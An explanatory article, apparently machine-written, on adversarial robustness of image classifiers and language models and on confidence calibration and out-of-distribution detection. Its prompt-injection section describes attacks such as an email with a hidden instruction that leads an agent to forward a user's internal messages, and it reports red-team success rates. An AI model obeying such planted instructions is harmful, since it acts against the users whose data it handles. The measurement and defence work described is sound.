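Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. Researchers cannot compute it exactly for most networks, so they estimate it by attacking the model and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. If a model classifies 92 of 100 images correctly and an attack then fools it on 25 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 67%. The true figure may be lower, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images.

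When *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of defences against adversarial inputs, there were already more than 3,000 papers on such inputs, but it was often unclear which defences worked. Some made the usual attacks fail without making the model any more robust. For instance, many attacks search for harmful inputs by following the slope of the model's output as the input changes. If a model rounds its inputs, a tiny change can have no effect on the output, so the attack has no slope to follow and won't find the harmful inputs that still exist.

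RobustBench tested every model with AutoAttack, independently of the people who had submitted the models. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which uses only the model's outputs. Each attack runs on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, so an image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four fail. For almost all the models, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than the original papers had reported.

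Developers can design defences around a standard test, so Croce and colleagues flagged results that might be unreliable and invited outsiders to attack the models in other ways. They also excluded certain designs, including models that use randomness and models whose output doesn't respond to small changes in the input. These restrictions made the ranking more trustworthy but left out some methods that may be useful, such as smoothing, which relies on randomness.

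The main ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and allows each colour value to change by at most 8/255, as in the worked example. In 2021, the top model, which had trained on extra images, classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The best model trained without extra images scored 88.50% and 64.58%. In a later copy of the ranking, which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used in a question for language models, the top entry is a 2023 network that had trained on 50 million additional synthetic images and scored 93.27% and 71.07%. The top model's gap between clean and robust accuracy had narrowed only from about 26 points to 22, on a task where ordinary networks classify about 99% of unaltered images correctly.

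Even robust models are robust only to small changes in pixel values. Croce and colleagues describe this robustness as necessary but not sufficient. They also found that robust models tend to be underconfident.

### Text has no small changes

A limit of 8/255 is useful because changes that small leave a picture of a dog recognizable as a dog. Text has no equivalent measure of distance. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not change what it means. Researchers therefore can't define a language model's robust accuracy by considering every change within a fixed distance of each input. They usually choose a set of scenarios and report how often an attacker gets the model to do something it shouldn't.

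Searching for harmful inputs is also harder with text than with images. An attacker can adjust pixel values gradually but has to change text in discrete steps, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks still unreliable for language models, and note that skilled people often find weaknesses that automated searches have missed.

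Attacks on language models include jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else tries to make the model act against the user. Prompt injection is a particular danger for agents because they read web pages, files and emails while they work. The model receives all of this as text, just as it receives the user's request, and nothing in the text reliably separates information from commands.

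Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), a report on the company's tests of these models, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. A user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, and the agent reads the email and forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't have to know who the user is, and can send the same email to a thousand people.

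### What developers measured in 2026

An attacker needs only one success, so an attack is more likely to work when the attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The single-attempt and 200-attempt rates are like pass@1 and pass@200 for the attacker.

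By September, results on a fixed set of attacks were much better. The security company Gray Swan built this test with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks that people had devised in public competitions and that had worked against several models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money.

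| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The percentages are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once. The Claude models ran without safeguards designed to prevent prompt injection. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest percentage, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted, since attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse than the rest.

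At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who reaches 1,000 agents should expect about one success. The attacker in this test also never learns from failure. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to them, and most failed more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had blocked nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

Anthropic's card also includes adaptive tests. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios, then had it make 200 attempts at each one. The following results are for a stronger version of Shade, trained longer and on more varied attacks. "Probes" are safeguards that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All the models could reason before acting.

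| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

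On the fixed test, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 for coding was 0.3% after 15 attempts. In this test, the attacker broke 38 of 40 scenarios. The probes blocked most of the individual attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios with 200 tries.

Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model". The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually can't see the system they are attacking and risks detection with every attempt. This is a good reason not to treat 57% as a forecast. But some attackers will be able to practise, especially against popular coding tools that anyone can install, and the same hidden instruction can reach many users at once.

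These figures depend as much on the attacker's strength as on the model's. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards. Against the newer Opus 5, an earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger version in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. An attack success rate of 0% may therefore mean only that the tester wasn't good enough.

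The model under test also didn't always answer, because Anthropic's products use classifiers that can pass a suspicious request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. That is encouraging, but the classifiers didn't divide the requests at random, so the ones Fable 5.1 answered may have been easier to resist. The overall rate of successful attacks matters more for users, since they get whichever model answers.

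Results also differ with the kind of work. When the models operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, and adding probes made no difference. In a test of web browsing, attackers had ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and a program in each environment checked whether the model had carried out the hidden instruction. (Anthropic does not describe the judge for the other tests.) Fable 5.1 carried out the instruction in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second check that blocks dangerous actions. However, Anthropic had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode, so the test does not show how well auto mode resists attacks designed to get past it.

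According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. The model therefore failed against 2.87% of indirect attacks, almost 300 times the rate for direct ones. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so these percentages can't rank their models against each other, even though 97% looks high next to Anthropic's results in the stronger coding test.

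### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Image classifiers become more robust with scale, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Their best model reached about 74%, and they predicted that further scaling would bring slow gains that level off near 90%. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed the original object. The limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, but apparently it doesn't always.

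*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) found that larger language models gained little or no robustness from size alone, but benefited more from adversarial training than smaller models did. This suggests that larger models learn defences better but still need to be trained in them.

Anthropic's 2026 results roughly fit this. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Opus 5, but it was more robust in both coding tests and in the browser. Opus 5 was more robust when operating a computer through the screen (with reasoning, 0.18% of attacks succeeded, against 2.25% for Sonnet 5). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the companies' training methods change between models and because Opus 4.8 answered many of the requests sent to Opus 5. In the earlier coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5.

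Longer reasoning looked more promising at first. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models spent more computation reasoning before they answered. Longer reasoning can, for example, help a model notice that an instruction came from a web page and not from the user. There were important exceptions, including requests where it was ambiguous whether the rules allowed an answer, because more reasoning can't settle what an unclear rule means.

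Anthropic's card lets readers check this on newer models and against stronger attackers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without probes.

| Test | Opus 5, with reasoning | Opus 5, without | Sonnet 5, with reasoning | Sonnet 5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |
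| Computer use | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Attacks succeeded less often with reasoning on in four of the six comparisons. The benefit was large for Opus 5 in computer use, but the same model did slightly worse with reasoning against the stronger coding attacker. These tests only switch reasoning on or off, so they don't test whether longer reasoning would have helped. Gray Swan also found that its previous "without thinking" runs for Claude 5 models had left reasoning on because the default setting had changed, so earlier comparisons of this kind need care.

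Older models show a similar but smaller effect. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's digest of an April 2026 system card, gives single-attempt attack success rates for computer use. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 17.8% with extended reasoning and 20.0% without it, and Sonnet 4.6 had 12.0% with it and 14.4% without. The newer Mythos Preview had 0.43% with it and 0.39% without. The drop from the older models to Mythos Preview was far larger than any drop from extended reasoning within a model.

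## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model's error, whether accidental or caused by an attack, does less harm if the model reports low confidence, because the user then knows to check the answer. Confidence scores can mislead because they are poorly calibrated (too high or too low) or because they discriminate poorly (they don't rank right answers above wrong ones). A model can have one problem without the other.

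### Measuring calibration

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's n answers into groups B₁ to B_m with similar confidence. For each group, they compare the average confidence, conf(B_j), with the share of right answers, acc(B_j). ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ_j (|B_j|/n) · |acc(B_j) − conf(B_j)|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average here, is 0.05. If the data distribution then shifts and the model states the same confidence but gets only 60 and 40 right, the gaps grow to 0.30 and 0.20, and ECE rises to 0.25.

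The shift hardly changes how well confidence ranks the answers, though, with AUROC falling only from 0.62 to 0.60. Confidence would still be about as useful as before for deciding which answers to check first, but anyone who relied on the percentages would be badly misled.

ECE does not measure whether a model gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. If the model had stated 70% confidence for each of the 200 answers before the shift, its ECE would have been 0, because 140 of them were right. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, because identical confidence scores would not have helped distinguish the 60 errors from the correct answers.

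The result also depends on the number of groups. With few groups, overconfident answers can cancel out underconfident ones in the same group. With many groups, each contains few answers, and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add up because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. The studies below use from 5 to 100 groups, so their ECE figures are comparable only within a study.

The Brier score avoids groups altogether. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p_i in an answer and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

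Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)².

Lower is better. In the example, it rises from 0.205 to 0.305. When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits into two parts:

Brier = Σ_j (|B_j|/n) · (conf(B_j) − acc(B_j))² + Σ_j (|B_j|/n) · acc(B_j) · (1 − acc(B_j)).

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second is small when the answers in each group are almost all right or almost all wrong, so it is lower when a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Before the shift, the parts are 0.005 and 0.200, for a Brier score of 0.205. For the model that always states 70%, they are 0 and 0.210, so its Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.210, despite its perfect ECE.

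A model gets the best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives a worse score of 0.25. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and developers can use one as a reward in training.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a score z_k for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

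p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

With T above 1, the probabilities move closer together and the model becomes less confident. With T below 1, it becomes more confident. The developer picks the T that makes the right answers most probable on a set of labelled examples held back from training. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. (The temperature setting for generating text uses the same formula.)

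Suppose a two-class model states 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time. A temperature T of about 1.6 lowers its confidence to 80%. If a shift then reduces its accuracy to 60% while its scores stay the same, the corrected confidence is 20 points too high. This is still better than the original confidence, which would be 30 points too high, but matching the new accuracy requires a T of about 5.4.

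The same procedure can do harm when a model is underconfident. If a model states 80% and is right 90% of the time, a T of about 0.6 raises its confidence to 90%. If a shift then reduces its accuracy to 75%, the corrected confidence is 15 points too high, while the original would have been only 5 points too high. The examples used to choose T show the gap between confidence and accuracy on those data, but not how that gap will change.

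### Image classifiers under shift

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident, and that larger ones tended to be more so. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for improving calibration and found that both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data shifted. A method that improved calibration on the original data did not necessarily improve it on shifted data.

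In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families to see whether newer models had the same problems. Expected calibration error (ECE) still generally rose as ImageNet photographs became blurrier or otherwise more degraded, but more slowly for two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on the original photographs but better calibrated on shifted ones. More pretraining data made models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, one model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspected that a model's design affected calibration more than the amount of pretraining data did.

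The next generation of models was underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models, including ConvNeXt and EVA, with three older ones. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but its underconfidence gave it a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling fixed this, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

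Distribution shift usually raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, so it can improve the calibration of an underconfident model. On ImageNetV2, the newer models' expected calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer models looked more robust partly because their original underconfidence offset the overconfidence caused by the shift.

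Temperature scaling on the original photographs removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. Compared with no correction, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of image corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. More elaborate recalibration methods also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, where the shift is more severe. Two of the older models, which were less robust, still benefited on both datasets. Even after these harmful corrections, the newer models had a lower ECE on severely shifted data than the older ones.

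Medical images were an exception. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. The two convolutional networks, the older ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. When the researchers degraded the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's stability on shifted photographs therefore probably came from pretraining on many similar photographs rather than from its design, and results from ImageNet may not hold for a hospital's own scans.

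Satellite images give an even clearer example of a correction that doesn't carry over. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models, eight of them pretrained on satellite or aerial images. They chose a temperature for each model using 400 clear images per dataset, then added simulated cloud. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy across the 16 models fell from 84% to 34%. The satellite models' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable under thick cloud, but a well-calibrated classifier would have become much less confident.

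A model's calibration on clear images was a poor guide to its calibration under cloud. The correlation between the two model rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Minderer and colleagues had found that the models best calibrated on ordinary photographs also tended to be the best calibrated on shifted ones, but that pattern evidently doesn't hold everywhere. Lehmann and colleagues also tried a final layer that estimates its own uncertainty. It roughly halved expected calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

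### Ways to obtain a language model's confidence

An image classifier normally outputs a probability for each class. A language model produces text, and there are several ways to get a confidence estimate from it.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it computes for each token. If the question is multiple choice, the probability of the letter "B" is the model's confidence in option B. With longer answers, the probability covers only one wording of the answer. When Qwen3-235B wrote about Richard Feynman's place of birth, its probability was split between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which are both right. To get around this, researchers can show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the word "true", a measure called P(True). Many companies don't give outsiders access to token probabilities, so outsiders can't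 use either method on those companies' models.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and use the share of responses that agree. This works with any model, but it takes more compute, and someone has to decide when two differently worded responses mean the same thing. It also can't detect a mistake that the model repeats on every run.

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. This needs only one run and no access to the model's internals, but the percentage is generated text, and models tend to generate the same few high numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to solve maths problems and state their confidence. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and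 most wrong answers also came with high confidence.

### The effect of post-training

Pretraining penalises a language model according to the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so training favours accurate probabilities. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions and to give responses that people prefer. The rewards used in post-training usually do not favour accurate probabilities in this way.

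*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to compare six open models before and after post-training. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but calibration got worse by every method they tried.

| Source of confidence | Average ECE after pretraining only | Average ECE after post-training, in chat format |
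|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Most of the increase for letter probabilities came from post-training itself. The chat format, which marks each part of the text as the user's or the model's, added only about 0.03.

The high figures for stated percentages need to be read with care, because the researchers asked for the model's confidence in all four options of each question, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that tends to agree with whatever answer it is shown does very badly on this test, even if it would rarely choose the wrong options itself.

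Models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer twice, once in its own earlier response and once in the user's message. The average stated percentage was 18 points higher for the model's "own" answer, and P(True) was 16 points higher. Putting the answer in the user's message reduced the average ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 without retraining. The effect varied a lot, and for Llama 3.1 70B the stated percentage changed by only 1.5 points.

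They did not test agreement between samples, but they cite research suggesting that training on human preferences concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If so, repeated samples would agree more often whether or not the answer is right, and confidence estimated from their agreement would also become too high.

Many developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding only correctness. Nothing in this reward keeps a model's stated confidence informative, so the training can damage ranking as well as calibration. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way on maths problems. Accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53. A smaller model fell from 0.64 to 0.50, so its confidence no longer indicated which answers were right. Wang and colleagues saw no such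 loss with another model, Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC on maths rose slightly from 0.72 to 0.73.

### Stated confidence in recent tests

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Fifty questions involved spatial reasoning and fifty were precise calculations. Another fifty asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The last fifty were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability that its answer was right. One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

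A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The table's last column gives the score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, which is a·(1 − a) for accuracy a.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
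|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report AUROC, but the last column gives some information about ranking. A score well below it is possible only if confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The person had the largest margin, followed by Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched Opus's Brier score mainly by getting more answers right. A score above the last column, as for Flash-Lite, could come from poor calibration, poor ranking or both. Flash-Lite's responses clustered near 25% and between 80% and 100%, and its stated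 confidence had little relation to its accuracy.

The mix of questions makes ranking easier than it often is in practice. A model only has to distinguish questions it can calculate, such as a square root, from unknowable ones, such as the colour of a kiosk. The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

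*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) reports an audit with harder and more realistic work. Six models answered 41 questions, three times each, about a made-up collection of financial and insurance documents. They used software tools to search the files and had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% when the folder held only the documents needed for the answer (the "clean" condition) and from 68% to 81% when it held the whole collection (the "buried" condition).

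In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for every answer. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it stated 90% or more, its average confidence was 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. Its confidence was also more useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right, since those it gave with 80% to 89% confidence were right only 65% of the time. Fable 5 became slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried and the search was harder. Its answers at 90% or above then had an average confidence of 93.5% and were right 88.9% of the time.

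Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers with buried evidence had a stated confidence of 80 or more. This share alone doesn't show overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model that stated 85% for every answer would still get 15% of them wrong, all with high confidence. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the reference, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", and a provisional rescoring lowered the share to about 50%. Sánchez, who runs the audit at a company called Toryx, also found that two of the 41 questions were defective. Rejecting correct answers makes models look more overconfident than they are, so the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol may be smaller than it seems.

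Grading is less of a problem in mathematics, where computers can check proofs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its probability of success on each, then spent almost three weeks attempting them, with web search, computation and several copies working in parallel. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that were already settled when the model gave its probabilities, and five that had no clear true-or-false form matching the original problem.

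The model settled nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, so it should have settled about 54.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's calibration was extremely poor, with an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, so it usually gave a higher probability to a conjecture it went on to settle than to one it didn't. It settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could have used the model's ranking to decide where to start, while ignoring the percentages.

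The way the model chose the conjectures probably made its overconfidence worse. Some estimates of difficulty are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and a list of problems rated likely to be solved will contain more of the optimistic ones. The result doesn't show how well the model judges problems that someone else has picked. The ranking is also less certain than the figure of 0.714 suggests. With nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and five of the nine came from two lines of argument. The overconfidence, however, is too large for chance to explain.

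### Does training for calibration carry over to new tasks?

Since post-training can damage a model's confidence, developers have tried to repair it in the same way, by adding a reward for calibration. Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it has answered. The model makes several attempts at each training problem. If s is the share of those attempts that succeed, and y is 1 if a particular attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, the two rewards for that attempt are

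1 − (p_before − s)² and 1 − (p_after − y)².

Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve this kind of problem, so the target for its stated confidence is its success rate. After reasoning, it can also use its working, so the target is whether this answer is right. The model also gets a reward for right answers. Without this reward, it could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

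The researchers trained the model on 30,000 maths problems, then tested it on new ones and on three other question sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table compares CALIBER with training for correctness alone for the larger model, using its confidence after answering.

| Test | Accuracy with CALIBER | ECE, correctness only | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, CALIBER |
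|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82% | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.528 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.503 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.509 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.506 | 0.673 |

Much of the benefit carried over to science and trivia, which is impressive for training on maths alone. It carried over less well to SimpleQA, where an ECE of 0.399 suggests that the model's average confidence was about 45% although only 5% of its answers were right. (The maths row is slightly flattering, because the researchers used the same maths problems to choose which version of the model to keep.)

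Calibration can improve on a new task without any improvement in ranking. On GPQA, CALIBER reduced the smaller model's ECE from 0.419 before training to 0.093, while its AUROC went from 0.584 to 0.585. The model became less confident about science questions in general, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

Training can also produce good calibration that disappears when the task changes. Finlay and colleagues tested a simplified version of another method, CoCA, which asks for confidence only before reasoning. On maths, the larger model achieved an ECE of 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. Its ECE rose to 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. All four ECEs fit a model that states about 80% confidence on every question. It looked well calibrated on maths because it got 83% of those problems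 right. Checking AUROC on maths would have revealed the problem before testing the model on new data.

Matching each confidence to the right target seems to matter most on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers swapped the two targets, both models had a higher ECE than with CALIBER on all three new kinds of question, although the smaller model's ECE on maths was slightly lower (0.024 against 0.028).

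Wang and colleagues tested transfer more broadly, with eight maths benchmarks and eight others that cover reading, trivia and general reasoning. They argue that models' habit of stating a few high confidence values limits this kind of training, since it can reward only the values a model produces. In one run, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. Their remedy, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on responses whose confidence values are spread over the whole range. Here are the averages for Qwen3-8B, where "calibration reward" means a reward for correctness plus one based on the Brier score.

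| Training | ECE, maths | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| Calibration reward | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.612 |

With both stages, ECE on the other tasks fell by more than half, although it was still twice as high as on maths. The gain in ranking carried over less well, with AUROC rising by 0.144 on maths and 0.056 on the other tasks. CalibSFT alone cut ECE on the other tasks almost in half but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. After CalibSFT alone, the stated percentages were therefore more realistic on average, but someone using them to choose which answers to check would have caught fewer errors than before the training.

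## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

A model does less harm if something stops it from answering when the input lies outside the domain the developer intended, or when its answer to a particular input may be wrong. These two cases call for different detectors.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Suppose a hospital runs a system meant for adults on 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which are of children. (The figures are invented.) The system misreads 10% of the adults' scans and 20% of the children's, so it makes 90 errors on adults and 20 on children. A perfect detector of children's scans would flag 100 scans, but it would catch only 20 of the 110 errors and would interrupt 80 correct answers. A perfect detector of errors would flag 110 scans and let through the 80 children's scans that the system read correctly.

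If the hospital only wants fewer mistakes, it should prefer the error detector. But it has good reason to want every child's scan flagged, including those the system gets right, if nobody has measured how accurate the system is on children's scans.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting misclassified inputs and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate problems, although they proposed the same score for both. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that developers also have to decide whether they want unfamiliar inputs flagged at all. For example, it is usually better for a model to read scans from another hospital correctly than to reject them. Designers try to keep a network's outputs the same under such changes,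 and the more they succeed, the less useful those outputs are for detecting the change.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Researchers usually report its AUROC, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and the detector flags the input if this is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10 images mixed with photographs of scenes, where this score had an AUROC of 0.95. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because its confidence on real digits was usually even higher. The score did much worse on subtle changes.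 For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC on blog posts was 0.61.

The maximum class probability measures how unsure a classifier is between the classes it knows, which can differ from how unfamiliar the input is. Some familiar inputs are ambiguous, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects with their own labels. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these photographs, and the AUROC for telling them apart from images of unknown classes was only about 0.6. Conversely, an unfamiliar input can have a feature that strongly suggests a known class. A classifier for cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane if the aeroplane has a feature that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

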